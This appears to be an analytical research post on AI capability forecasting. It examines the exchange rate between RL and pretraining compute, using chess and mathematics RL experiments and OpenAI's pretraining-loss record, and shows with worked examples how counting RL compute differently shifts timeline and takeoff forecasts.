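The 10,000-to-100 rate describes o1 and o3 reasonably well on competition mathematics, but there is too little evidence to treat it as a general constant. The millionfold requirement for the next large gain is even less well supported, because it multiplies that rate by another taken partly from board games, and an error in either changes the answer by several orders of magnitude. Continued progress in 2026 does not refute Ord's view that the easy gains were ending, since he had allowed for one or two more jumps. But it does not support the stronger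 suggestion that adding compute had stopped making models more intelligent.

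## Experiments and training records that compare the two kinds of compute

Ord's exchange rates rely on graphs OpenAI published of its own training runs. Comparing RL with pretraining directly requires training many models with different amounts of each, which would be far too expensive at commercial size. Shen and colleagues made the comparison in chess, because small models can learn to play it fairly well and a program can check every move.

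### Two budgets in chess

The chess models process a game as text, with four tokens for each move: the piece, the square it leaves, the square it reaches, and a marker for special cases such as check. In pretraining, the models learned to predict the next token in human games from the website Lichess. Shen and colleagues trained models of ten sizes, from 5 million to 1 billion parameters. Before RL, they fine-tuned the models on written-out "reasoning", which listed several ways the game might continue and then gave the correct moves.

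For the main comparison, they took four sizes between 20 million and 680 million parameters, stopped pretraining at various points, and ran RL from there, for 36 combinations in all. One formula describes the results:

R = f(L) + g(N, T) × (log C_RL − log C_ref)

R is the share of puzzles the model solves on its first try, and L is its pretraining loss. N is the number of parameters, and T is the number of pretraining tokens. C_ref is fixed at 10^20 FLOP of RL compute, so f(L) is the value of R after that much RL. The slope g is how much R increases with each tenfold increase in RL compute.

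Pretraining therefore affects the result in two ways. Models with lower pretraining loss score higher after the same amount of RL, and models pretrained on more tokens improve faster during RL. At 10^20 FLOP of RL, ranking the models by pretraining loss gives almost the same order as ranking them by score (a rank correlation of 0.99). Loss predicted scores less well before RL, so some of the benefit of better pretraining became visible only afterwards. How fast a model improves is harder to predict than its score. It depends mostly on the number of pretraining tokens (a correlation of 0.84) and only slightly on model size.

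When extra pretraining increases the gains from RL, the amount of RL compute it can replace grows as RL is scaled up. In a hypothetical example, after 10^18 FLOP of RL, a lightly pretrained model solves 20% of puzzles and gains 4 percentage points per OOM of further RL, while a model with ten times the pretraining solves 26% and gains 6 points per OOM. The weaker model needs another 1.5 OOMs of RL, or about 30 times as much, to reach 26%. After 10^20 FLOP of RL, the models solve 28% and 38%, and the weaker model needs another 2.5 OOMs, or about 300 times as much, to reach 38%. The multiplier rises tenfold because the model with more pretraining gains more from each OOM of RL.

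Pretraining and RL are thus partly complements, so no fixed exchange rate can convert one kind of compute into the other. If a company keeps adding RL to one pretrained model, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, each additional order of magnitude of RL compute should replace less pretraining compute than the last.

If b is constant, a company that can choose both inputs does best by using b times as much compute for RL as for pretraining, so b can be calculated from the best split. For the 20-million-parameter model, the best RL share rose from 5% to 32% as the compute budget grew, so b rose from about 0.05 to 0.47. Part of this increase comes from keeping the model small, since more pretraining eventually does little for a model of that size. Shen and colleagues also used their formula to choose the best model size for each budget. The best RL share then rose only from about 20% for a 50-million-parameter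 model to 28% for a 680-million-parameter one, so b rose from about 0.25 to 0.39. A forecaster who expects companies to enlarge their models as they scale up RL could therefore use a constant b without a large error, at least over a range like this one.

### What RL added to the chess models

Given 16 tries at each puzzle, the larger models improved little with RL and sometimes got slightly worse. Only the 20-million-parameter model improved sharply on this measure, and it did so early in RL.

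To find the reason, Shen and colleagues examined the probabilities the models gave to individual moves. On easy puzzles, RL mostly raised the probability of correct moves that the model already rated as likely. On hard ones, it sometimes lifted a correct move from under 5% probability into the model's top three, but it also made wrong moves more likely. The models learned to consider more alternatives but not to look further ahead, and they still had trouble finding continuations longer than five moves.

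This evidence supports both sides of the debate about whether RL teaches a model anything new. RL uncovered some moves that the model would almost never have played otherwise, but much of the gain was in reliability.

Time horizons depend heavily on reliability. If a task has 20 steps and a model gets each one right 90% of the time, with no chance to correct mistakes, it completes 12% of such tasks. At 95% per step, it completes 36%. RL could therefore lengthen time horizons considerably without teaching a model any new steps. The same improvement might contribute much less in Davidson's model and GATE, which depend on whether AI can do the last remaining tasks at all. One value of b may therefore not suit both time-horizon forecasts and forecasts from these two models.

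### From chess to language models

Shen and colleagues checked their results on a language model with 1 billion parameters. They pretrained it mostly on mathematical text, saved 14 versions at points between 10 billion and 200 billion tokens, and ran RL on about 25,000 mathematics problems. Again, versions with lower loss scored higher after RL, and longer pretraining made the slope steeper. Because they used only one model size, they could not test how the best split changes as models grow.

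Xiaomi pretrained MiMo-V2.6, a commercial model, with more than 100,000 times as much compute as the largest chess runs used. The chess models also trained on chess in both pretraining and RL, and the language model trained on mathematics in both. A commercial model learns from text about almost everything and then gets RL on a narrower set of tasks, so a lower average loss may be a weaker guide to how well it will do on any one of them. I expect the complementarity to carry over to commercial models, since RL can only reward good attempts if a model sometimes makes them, but there is no reason to expect the same percentages.

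### Ceilings in longer RL runs

Khatri and colleagues carried RL training much further, mostly with a single pretrained model of 8 billion parameters and mathematics problems. Their experiments took more than 400,000 chip-hours, including 100,000 for the longest run. DeepSeek also used 100,000 chip-hours, on older chips, for the RL of R1-Zero, a forerunner of R1, so the study is close in scale to a real RL run of early 2025.

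Their S-shaped curve has a midpoint C_mid, a steepness B and a ceiling A. If B is 1, the model has achieved half of its total gain at C_mid, 91% at ten times that compute and 99% at a hundred times. The first tenfold increase in compute after the midpoint therefore adds 41% of the total gain, and the second adds 8%. The straight line in the chess formula approximates the part of this curve before it flattens. Only the 20-million-parameter chess runs were long enough to show a ceiling, and in those runs too, the ceiling was higher for models with lower pretraining loss.

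Khatri and colleagues also changed parts of the RL method one at a time. Some changes raised the ceiling, while others mainly affected how quickly the model approached it:

| Change | Main effect |
|---|---|
| Newer formulas for updating the model (GSPO or CISPO instead of DAPO) | Much higher ceiling |
| Higher precision in the model's last layer | Ceiling rises from 0.52 to 0.61 |
| Larger batches, or a larger pretrained model | Higher ceiling |
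| Generating attempts continuously during training | Nearly the same ceiling, reached sooner |
| Order of problems, scaling of rewards, penalties for long answers | Mostly speed |

Software efficiency usually means reaching the same performance with less compute, which describes a change that only affects speed but not one that raises the ceiling. With the old precision, no amount of RL compute would have brought the model to a success rate of 0.55, so the compute-equivalent gain at that score, measured in RL compute, is infinite. Small experiments can also be misleading, because some methods that do better in short runs have lower ceilings.

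The curves predicted the rest of a run well. One fitted to the first 50,000 chip-hours of the longest run closely matched the next 50,000. But the added compute went to repeating the same set of about 53,000 problems, and the test problems came from that set too. Companies also add new tasks as they scale up, and DeepSeek credited such additions for the gains of its V4.1-Flash model. The ceiling in these experiments applies to one model, one method and one collection of problems, and RL with a broader collection might go well beyond it.

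### Commercial models

No developer has published a comparable set of experiments on a commercial model. Xiaomi's division of compute for MiMo-V2.6 may be close to the best split according to the chess formula, but a different split might have worked better in practice.

For most other models, even the amount of RL compute is a guess. In the data behind its analysis of capability trends, Epoch AI assumes that the additional post-training of Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese reasoning model from late 2025, took between 1% and 100% as much compute as pretraining. This range hardly affects a one-pool forecast, because the total varies only by a factor of two, but for a forecaster who wants to estimate b, the RL figure could be wrong by a factor of 100.

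### The acceleration of 2024

Because the inputs are so uncertain, forecasters often look for RL's effect in the pace of progress. Epoch AI took the best score on its Capabilities Index (ECI) at each date from December 2021 to December 2025 and fitted two straight lines that meet at a breakpoint. In the best fit, the break falls on 8 April 2024, and growth rises from 8.3 points a year to 15.5. The 90% interval for the speedup is 1.3 to 3.1 times. Two lines fitted better than one in 80 to 90% of resampled datasets, depending on the penalty for the extra parameters, but Epoch AI did not test the two-line fit against smooth exponential growth.

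Epoch AI notes that the break roughly coincides with the rise of reasoning models, but OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024, five months after the estimated break and more than three weeks after the end of its 90% interval. Some of the acceleration may have had another cause, since Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro had already raised the best score from 127 to 132 that spring. The method may also date the break too early, because if scores jump suddenly, two lines that have to meet will fit best when they meet somewhat before the jump. Epoch AI analysed METR's time horizons in the same way and found that their growth sped up by 40%, with a break in October 2024.

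The best score does seem to have jumped. It rose by 10 points between late May and mid-December 2024, when the full version of o1 came out, and then took eleven months to rise by another 12. From o1 onwards, growth was about 13 points a year, which is faster than before 2024 but slower than 15.5. This suggests that part of the measured acceleration was a one-time effect of introducing reasoning training. A forecaster who extends 15.5 points a year into the future assumes that similar gains will keep occurring.

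The industry trend may also combine separate accelerations at different companies. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a forum thread begun in 2024, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist points out that the 2024 acceleration was OpenAI's. Progress in Anthropic's models did not accelerate that year, but it roughly doubled in speed in late 2025. People tend to attribute this later acceleration to coding agents that help with AI research, but nostalgebraist asks whether it is the same speedup from RL that OpenAI had a year earlier.

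If so, the industry's best score could keep rising quickly even if each company's boost was temporary, because a different company would then be in the lead. It would also be a mistake to count Anthropic's acceleration as evidence that AI had begun to speed up research. Either explanation would produce a steeper line, so the scores alone can't show which is correct.

### OpenAI's pretraining record

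Pretraining loss offers a way to separate pretraining from RL. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, stresses that this loss does not depend on RL. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published his company's loss curve in response to the one Pachocki had published for OpenAI.

OpenAI's chart shows log-perplexity, which *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Given the first three words, the model assigns a probability to "chocolate". Log-perplexity is the average negative logarithm of the probabilities the model assigns to each token in a text, so a lower number means better predictions. OpenAI measured it on code from its own codebase that it had kept out of training.

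Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two joined lines to the log-perplexity of OpenAI's 13 models. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since then, 7.1 times as fast. Annual growth in the typical probability that a model assigned to the correct token
 rose from about 2% to about 17%.

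The record supports attributing most of the gains up to 2025 to post-training, as the comparison of GPT-4o with o3 showed. The same inference fails for 2026 because pretraining improved as well. If the pattern from the chess experiments holds for large models, a lower pretraining loss would have raised scores even with the same amount of RL, and any additional pretraining data would also have made RL more productive.

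This changes how to interpret OpenAI's steady progress from o3 to GPT-6 Astra, as RL became a large part of its budget. Returns to RL may have held steady, or they may have fallen while better pretraining offset the decline, the possibility that Halstead's "pretraining overhang" raises for the AI Futures Model. A forecaster who attributes the whole gain to RL will set b too high.

Raschka regrets that the chart doesn't show how much compute each model used. Without those figures, nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much of the improvement came from larger training runs and how much from better algorithms or data. In a one-pool forecast, larger runs would raise C and better algorithms or data would raise S, and only the rise in S would be evidence about the returns to research.

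gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers a fairly ordinary explanation for the sudden change. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described the model code-named Spud, from about March 2026, as the result of two years of research coming together. Once the problems were solved, OpenAI could also use the larger clusters that had become available in the meantime. gw thinks this should be the default explanation until someone finds a better one. Mowshowitz makes an observation that fits it: GPT-4.5, the unusually large model of early 2025, had about the same loss as the much later GPT-5.5. Part of the improvement in 2026 therefore only regained a level that OpenAI had already reached with a more expensive model.

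If gw is right, the fast fall in loss is a period of catching up, and extrapolating it for years would repeat the mistake of extrapolating RL's early growth. Pachocki is more optimistic and, according to Lorica, thinks AI could help produce a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms as early as 2027.

The measurements are also open to doubt. OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz reports a concern that the chart may not correct for this. If the new tokens are longer, each is harder to predict, and the chart would understate the progress between those two models. The comparison of GPT-4o with o3 is unaffected, because both came after the change. Ord suspects that the shape of the whole curve could be an artifact. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that OpenAI acknowledges having little held-out data. Loss on one company's code is also a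 narrow test, and pretraining could improve predictions of code much more than predictions of other text.

Pachocki published the record partly to propose that companies agree on limits to pretraining loss until they can monitor AI better. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, support the idea but prefer other ways of slowing development, and they note that Pachocki lists progress outside pretraining among its difficulties. Anthropic also expects that such a limit would push companies to get more out of RL. In the chess experiments, more RL on a fixed pretrained model kept raising the success rate, though the earlier pretraining largely determined how fast it rose. Khatri and colleagues' results suggest that companies under such a limit could also raise RL's performance ceiling with better RL methods.

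## Which forecasts change with the choice

None of the main forecasting models has a separate term for RL compute. The table shows which part of each model includes it, followed by Epoch AI's estimate for reasoning models and the two analyses that treat RL separately.

| Model or analysis | Where RL goes | What fixes the training requirement | What happens when RL growth slows |
|---|---|---|---|
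| Biological anchors | One pool with pretraining; late feedback raises the requirement | The brain's computing power and the horizon length | Nothing |
| Full Takeoff Model | One pool; any extra benefit goes into S | Biological anchors | Nothing, but the forecast is too fast if S comes from years of rapid RL growth |
| *GATE* | One continuous training run; users can also enter gains as software or a larger inference multiplier | Biological anchors | Nothing |
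| AI Futures Model | One pool; any extra benefit goes into S | Trends in time horizon, coding uplift and revenue | Nothing, unless the forecaster lowers a growth rate by hand |
| Whitfill and colleagues | Total research compute | No requirement; the milestones are time horizons | Nothing until total compute slows |
| Davidson and Houlden | Software | No requirement; the simulation starts once AI can do all AI research | Hardware is already fixed, but r may include gains that cannot recur |
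| Epoch AI's estimate for reasoning models | Algorithmic progress | None | Measured software progress falls |
| Epoch AI's convergence projection; Ord's exchange rates | An input of its own | None | Progress slows unless something else speeds up |

How far a missing slowdown throws off a forecast depends on how the forecaster estimated the other inputs.

It is hard to judge the size of the error from published dates, because the models also differ in their milestones and requirements. Kokotajlo and colleagues report that GATE's median inputs give a date of 2034 for artificial general intelligence. Kokotajlo's own exponential trend gave the same year for a different milestone, the Automated Coder, and he inferred its requirement from task lengths rather than biology. An invented example can hold everything constant except the treatment of RL.

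### A worked example

Suppose a company's pretraining compute starts at 1 unit and grows fourfold a year, while its software becomes three times as efficient each year. RL compute rises from 0.01 to 1 unit in eight months, reaching 28% of the total, and then also grows fourfold a year. These numbers are hypothetical, but they follow the pattern in Epoch AI's projection of rapid growth followed by convergence.

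Suppose also that the formula with a separate RL term is exactly right and that b is 0.5, so each OOM of RL compute adds half an OOM of effective compute. Over the eight months, software adds 0.32 OOMs, pretraining 0.40 and RL 1.00, for a total of 1.72.

Three forecasters observe this gain and estimate when the company will reach a milestone another 6 OOMs away.

The one-pool forecaster adds the two kinds of compute. The pool has grown from 1.01 to 3.52 units, or 0.54 OOMs. If software grew at its usual threefold a year, compute and software together account for only 0.86 of the 1.72 OOMs. The forecaster treats the rest as a one-time surprise and projects 1.08 OOMs a year, 0.48 from software and 0.60 from compute.

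The software forecaster uses the same pool but attributes everything the pool doesn't explain to better software. That implies 1.18 OOMs of software progress in eight months, or 1.77 OOMs (58-fold) a year. Adding 0.60 for future compute gives 2.37 OOMs a year.

The forecaster who treats RL as a separate input has the right formula. Future progress is 1.38 orders of magnitude (OOMs) a year, with 0.48 from software, 0.60 from pretraining and 0.30 from RL.

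| Forecast | OOMs a year | Years to the milestone | Share of progress from compute growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pool | 1.08 | 5.6 | 56% |
| Unexplained gain counted as software | 2.37 | 2.5 | 25% |
| Separate input | 1.38 | 4.3 | 65% |

The one-pool date is 1.2 years too late because the forecast leaves out the extra gain RL continues to bring. The software date is 1.8 years too early because its forecast assumes the RL boom never ends. Extrapolating from a measurement that counts only pretraining as compute, as Epoch AI's measurement of o1's benefit did, would give an even earlier date of 2.3 years.

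During the boom, however, the one-pool forecast looks much worse than it is. It predicts only half of the actual gain in the first eight months, so anyone scoring forecasts then would conclude that the old trend was far too slow. Over the following year, it falls short by 0.3 OOMs, while the software forecast overshoots by 1 OOM.

In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters, AI experts and he himself had all expected too little. Only company leaders had expected too much, and only slightly. This is good evidence against forecasts that ignored the acceleration, but weaker evidence that the faster pace will continue, since we can't infer from 18 months of a boom what will follow it. However, Todd points out that pretraining, RL, longer thinking and agent scaffolding have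 all kept working, so a slowdown in one of them would not necessarily stop progress.

### When the requirement comes from the same trend

So far, all three forecasters agree that the milestone is 6 OOMs away. That is reasonable for models that base the compute requirement on biology, since the brain's computing power doesn't depend on how anyone counts RL. The AI Futures Model instead estimates the distance from the growth of capabilities, so an error in effective compute can change both the estimated speed and the estimated distance.

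Suppose the one-pool forecaster measures the distance this way, using only the eight months of the boom. Capability has risen as much as 1.72 OOMs of effective compute would normally raise it, but the forecaster has counted only 0.86. Each step in capability therefore appears to need half as many OOMs as it does, and the milestone appears to be 3 OOMs away. At 1.08 OOMs a year, the company would reach it in 2.8 years.

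The one-pool forecast was more than a year too late and is now a year and a half too early, although its projected growth rate has not changed. A model that pools RL with pretraining can therefore forecast too late or too early, depending on where its requirement comes from. If the forecaster instead raises software growth to match the observed gain, the distance returns to 6 OOMs, but the forecast becomes the software forecast of 2.5 years.

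The AI Futures Project's newer methods, based on coding uplift and revenue, don't avoid the problem by themselves, because they change the measure of capability but still relate it to effective compute. Lifland and colleagues found that revenue had risen tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. That relationship could be right even if the forecaster is wrong about how much compute and research produced those 15 points.

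### Compute slowdowns

Suppose that growth in both kinds of compute falls from fourfold to twofold a year, while software keeps improving at the rate each forecaster has estimated. The one-pool date becomes 2.2 years later and the separate-input date 2.1 years later, but the software date becomes less than five months later. A policymaker who relied on the software forecast would conclude that limiting compute hardly delays the milestone, although in this example the limit lengthens the original wait by about half.

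Slowing only one kind of compute separates the forecasts further:

| What stops growing after the first eight months | Delay, one pool | Delay, gain counted as software | Delay, separate input |
|---|---|---|---|
| RL compute | under 2 months | under 1 month | 1.2 years |
| Pretraining compute | 6 months | 3 months | 3.4 years |

When the two kinds of compute are added into one pool, the kind that is still growing soon makes up most of the total, so freezing the other has little lasting effect. When they are separate inputs, growth in one can't make up for the missing contribution of the other unless that growth speeds up. These figures assume that the company doesn't move the unused budget to the kind that is still growing. If it did, the delay would disappear in the one-pool formula but only shrink in the separate-input formula.

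The bottom row resembles proposals to limit pretraining while leaving RL alone. A limit on pretraining loss, like the one Pachocki suggested, would be stricter in one respect than a limit on compute, because better algorithms and data also lower loss. It may be weaker in practice, because developers could game the measure, as Larsen and colleagues warn. Estimating how much delay such a limit would cause requires an assumption about how well RL can substitute for pretraining, and a one-pool model assumes that it substitutes perfectly.

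The example also assumes that software progress doesn't depend on compute. Whitfill and colleagues instead assume that it depends entirely on compute for experiments. Under that assumption, halving compute growth eventually halves software growth too, and all three forecasts roughly double, to 11.1, 5.1 and 8.7 years. The treatment of RL still affects the dates, but a slowdown now lengthens each forecast by about the same proportion.

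An appendix to their paper examines a similar error from a different division of compute. If compute for training and compute for experiments grow at different rates, their main formula leaves out

(s_E − (λ/β) × s_C) × (growth of training compute − growth of experiment compute)

where s_E and s_C are the shares of experiments and training. For one of their checks, they assume that training takes a tenth of research compute. With λ/β at 0.95, the first bracket is then about 0.8. If training compute grew by 0.3 OOMs a year more than experiment compute, the formula would understate the growth of effective compute by about 0.24 OOMs a year. Whitfill and colleagues think the error is probably small for training and experiments. It could be much larger for pretraining and RL, because RL grew so much faster from such a small share.

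An increase in pretraining can hide the end of an RL boom for a while. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicted a large increase in training compute in 2026, probably mostly for pretraining. Its author had expected progress in 2026 to be a bit slower than in 2025, but then revised the forecast to a decent amount faster, partly because of this expected increase. If pretraining in the worked example grows tenfold in the year after the boom and then returns to fourfold growth, total progress falls from 2.58 OOMs a year during the boom to 1.78 the next year and 1.38 the year after. The temporary increase in pretraining accounts for 0.4 of the 1.78 OOMs.

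### Takeoff

The software forecaster overestimates software progress by a factor of 3.7. Anyone who uses that estimate to calculate r, the returns to software research, overestimates r by the same factor. If r is really 0.5, the forecaster gets about 1.85. That is above the threshold of 1, so the forecaster predicts a software-only acceleration that could not happen.

Davidson and Houlden's formula shows how far apart the two predictions are. With their median of 0.3 for αλ, each doubling of software takes 23% longer than the last when r is 0.5, and 9% less time when r is 1.85. After ten doublings, a further doubling takes eight times as long as the first in the true case, but only 0.4 times as long in the forecast. (This leaves out the gradual fall in r that they assume as software approaches its limits.)

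An error of this size would push any true value above 0.27 over the threshold. It would also affect both timelines and takeoff, because the same inflated software growth makes automation look closer and later progress look faster. Kokotajlo and colleagues deliberately link the two in the AI Futures Model. Each doubling of AI's effect on research takes less than about 70% as long as the last in 17% of all their simulations, and in 35% of those that reach a superhuman coder in 2027. Such a link can be justified, but a forecaster who miscounts RL compute will find short timelines and fast takeoff together even if the link isn't real.

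*Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) considers inventions that become more valuable as training runs grow, the problem that made Anson Ho more doubtful about an explosion. In Davidson's made-up example, the mixture-of-experts architecture multiplies efficiency by 1.1 at 10^20 FLOP and by four at 10^25. He agrees that such inventions weaken the case for an explosion, because some of their benefit depends on growing hardware. But he thinks the effect is small if companies measure software progress every few months, as he guesses they do.

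His numbers make this plausible. The advantage grows about 3.6-fold over five OOMs of compute. If compute grows fourfold a year, it grows by only 0.2 OOMs in four months, and the advantage grows by about 5%. A company that compares each new method with the previous one at the current scale will therefore credit new research with little of the advantage's later growth.

Measuring often doesn't protect against miscounting RL in the same way. In the worked example, the error is largest when the forecaster looks only at the eight months of the boom. The company would also have to hold RL compute fixed when it compares methods. If it compares one finished model with the next, and the newer model had ten times as much RL, it will count the extra RL as better software however often it measures. Davidson wants companies to publish the data needed to check his argument. Figures that list RL compute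 separately would be more useful for this than a single rate of algorithmic progress.

### Different values of b and different starting points

The example uses b = 0.5, which is higher than Ord's estimate of one third and most of the values from the chess experiments. It also starts with very little RL. The next table varies both b and the starting amount of RL. RL still reaches 1 unit after eight months, and the last three columns give the years needed to cover 6 OOMs.

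| b | Starting RL compute | One pool | Gain counted as software | Separate input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.07 | 0.01 | 5.6 | 5.6 | 5.4 |
| 0.25 | 0.01 | 5.6 | 3.7 | 4.9 |
| 0.33 | 0.01 | 5.6 | 3.2 | 4.7 |
| 0.5 | 0.01 | 5.6 | 2.5 | 4.3 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 5.6 | 1.6 | 3.6 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 5.6 | 3.6 | 4.3 |
| 0.5 | 0.397 | 5.6 | 4.3 | 4.3 |

When b is about 0.07, the choice hardly matters. The hundredfold increase in RL then adds 0.14 OOMs, almost exactly what a one-pool forecaster would expect from the growth of the pool. Nothing is left over to count as software, and RL adds very little afterwards.

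At the better-supported values of a quarter to a third, pooling the two inputs gives a forecast less than a year too late, while counting the gain as software gives one 1.2 to 1.5 years too early. So if the training requirement comes from independent evidence, a forecaster who cannot separate the two inputs will be more accurate pooling them and keeping the older estimate of software progress. This would also be true at b = 1, though both errors would then be about two years.

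The starting amount matters because it determines how much of the past gain cannot be repeated. In the bottom row, RL begins at 0.397 units, so over the eight months it already grows at the fourfold annual rate that continues afterwards. The software forecast gets the date right because the contribution it wrongly attributes to software will recur each year. But this error makes measured software growth 1.6 times too high, which would raise an r of 0.5 to 0.8 and an r of 0.7 to above the threshold. A forecast can therefore predict the wrong kind of takeoff even when its timeline is right.

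Companies that have already reached convergence are in roughly this position, provided the forecaster uses only data from after convergence. There is probably less than a year of such data for the leading companies, and OpenAI's overlaps with the sudden improvement in pretraining.

### Forecasts that change little

A longer calibration period dilutes the boom. Suppose that in the years before the boom, the company's RL compute was too small to affect either the pool or capability, so that software and pretraining account for all earlier progress. The software forecaster's results then depend on how far back the data go:

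| Length of the data, including the boom | Measured software growth, OOMs a year | Measured r, if the true value is 0.5 | Years to the milestone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 1.77 | 1.85 | 2.5 |
| 2 years | 0.91 | 0.95 | 4.0 |
| 5 years | 0.65 | 0.68 | 4.8 |
| 10 years | 0.56 | 0.59 | 5.1 |

With five years of data, the date is within six months of the correct 4.3 years, and r is no longer close to the threshold. Longer periods make the date less accurate because they contain hardly any of RL's continuing contribution. Data covering just under three years would give exactly the right date, but only because the two errors happen to cancel.

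However, a long period also dilutes real changes. Of the eight curves that Epoch AI fitted to recent progress, the best overall used one line for reasoning models and another for the rest. Reasoning models started with a one-time jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. A forecaster should count the jump once, but whether to extend the steeper line depends on what caused the faster improvement. Epoch AI compared the curves mainly by how well they predicted the following six months, and never looked more than a year ahead, so the test favours curves that fit an ongoing boom. Several accelerating curves also did well, and Epoch AI could not settle on a precise growth rate.

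Another safeguard is to limit how far a recent trend is extended. Kokotajlo and colleagues use the rule of thumb that a trend will probably continue for about as long as it has already lasted. If the software forecaster applied this rule, they would project growth of 2.37 OOMs a year for another eight months, then the one-pool rate of 1.08. This would put the milestone 4.8 years away instead of 2.5, a large improvement for a forecaster who has no information about RL compute.

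If the forecaster treats the boom as a one-time step, the disagreement matters less for distant milestones. The one-pool forecast leaves 0.86 OOMs of the gain unexplained. Counting them as progress already made brings any milestone about ten months closer at that forecast's rate. This is minor for a forecast like Cotra's original one, which had about twelve OOMs to cover, but important if the milestone is two years away. If the forecaster extends the faster rate instead, the forecasts differ more for more distant milestones. For a milestone 12 OOMs away, the three forecasts in the worked example are 11.1, 5.1 and 8.7 years.

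The treatment of RL also matters less once AI does most of the research. If automation makes software progress ten times as fast after the first 3 of the 6 OOMs, the remaining 3 take just under seven months in the one-pool forecast, a little over six with a separate input, and two in the software forecast. The forecasts differ by only about five months over this stretch because software progress now contributes more than additional chips. But the first 3 OOMs still take 2.8, 2.2 and 1.3 years respectively, so the choice still affects when automation begins. Kokotajlo and colleagues say that software accounts for most of the progress towards general AI in most of their simulations.

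Forecasts of this kind have recently moved much earlier. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, November 2026) predicted that an AI able to replace all of a company's human researchers would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. In August, Kokotajlo, whose timelines were the shortest, had given only a 50% chance of this before 2029. The main reason for the change was METR's estimate that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as its historical rate, with roughly 80% of the acceleration due to AI. Lifland and colleagues infer from this that AI alone had sped up progress 1.7 times. Even the most aggressive version of their August model had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November.

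This forecast depends less on how compute is counted than on what caused the acceleration, which nostalgebraist suspects may be a late boost from large-scale RL. A speedup of 1.7 times is about 2^0.8, or 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale. If RL explained most of the doubling and AI assistance only 20%, AI assistance would account for a speedup of about 1.15 times, and there would be much less reason to abandon the August forecast.

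Some evidence for AI assistance comes from measures of how people work rather than from capability scores. Lifland and colleagues also extrapolate from the share of research tasks that Anthropic has automated, which points to late 2027, and from employees' reports of how much AI speeds up their work, which point to mid-2028. At OpenAI, contributors to the Codex coding tool merged very-high-effort code on about 8% of working days, up from about 2% a year earlier, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. A delayed RL boost cannot directly explain these changes, although better models would help people work faster whatever made them better. None of these measures shows how much faster the research itself is progressing, so AI assistance and a delayed RL boost could both be contributing to Anthropic's acceleration.

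If RL caused the recent speedup, the first milestone wouldn't necessarily come much later. Lifland and colleagues' simplest method, which assumes that research skill keeps improving at its recent pace without further acceleration, gives a date of July or September 2027. By nostalgebraist's account, OpenAI's progress stayed roughly steady after its own jump in pace, so Anthropic's faster progress might also last until that date. The forecasts would differ more in the months before and after it. If AI assistance caused the speedup, each improvement should make the next one come sooner, and Lifland and colleagues' full model gives a median of February 2027 when required to match the 1.7-fold speedup. If the cause was RL, the data don't yet show this feedback, so the speedup is not evidence that progress will keep accelerating.
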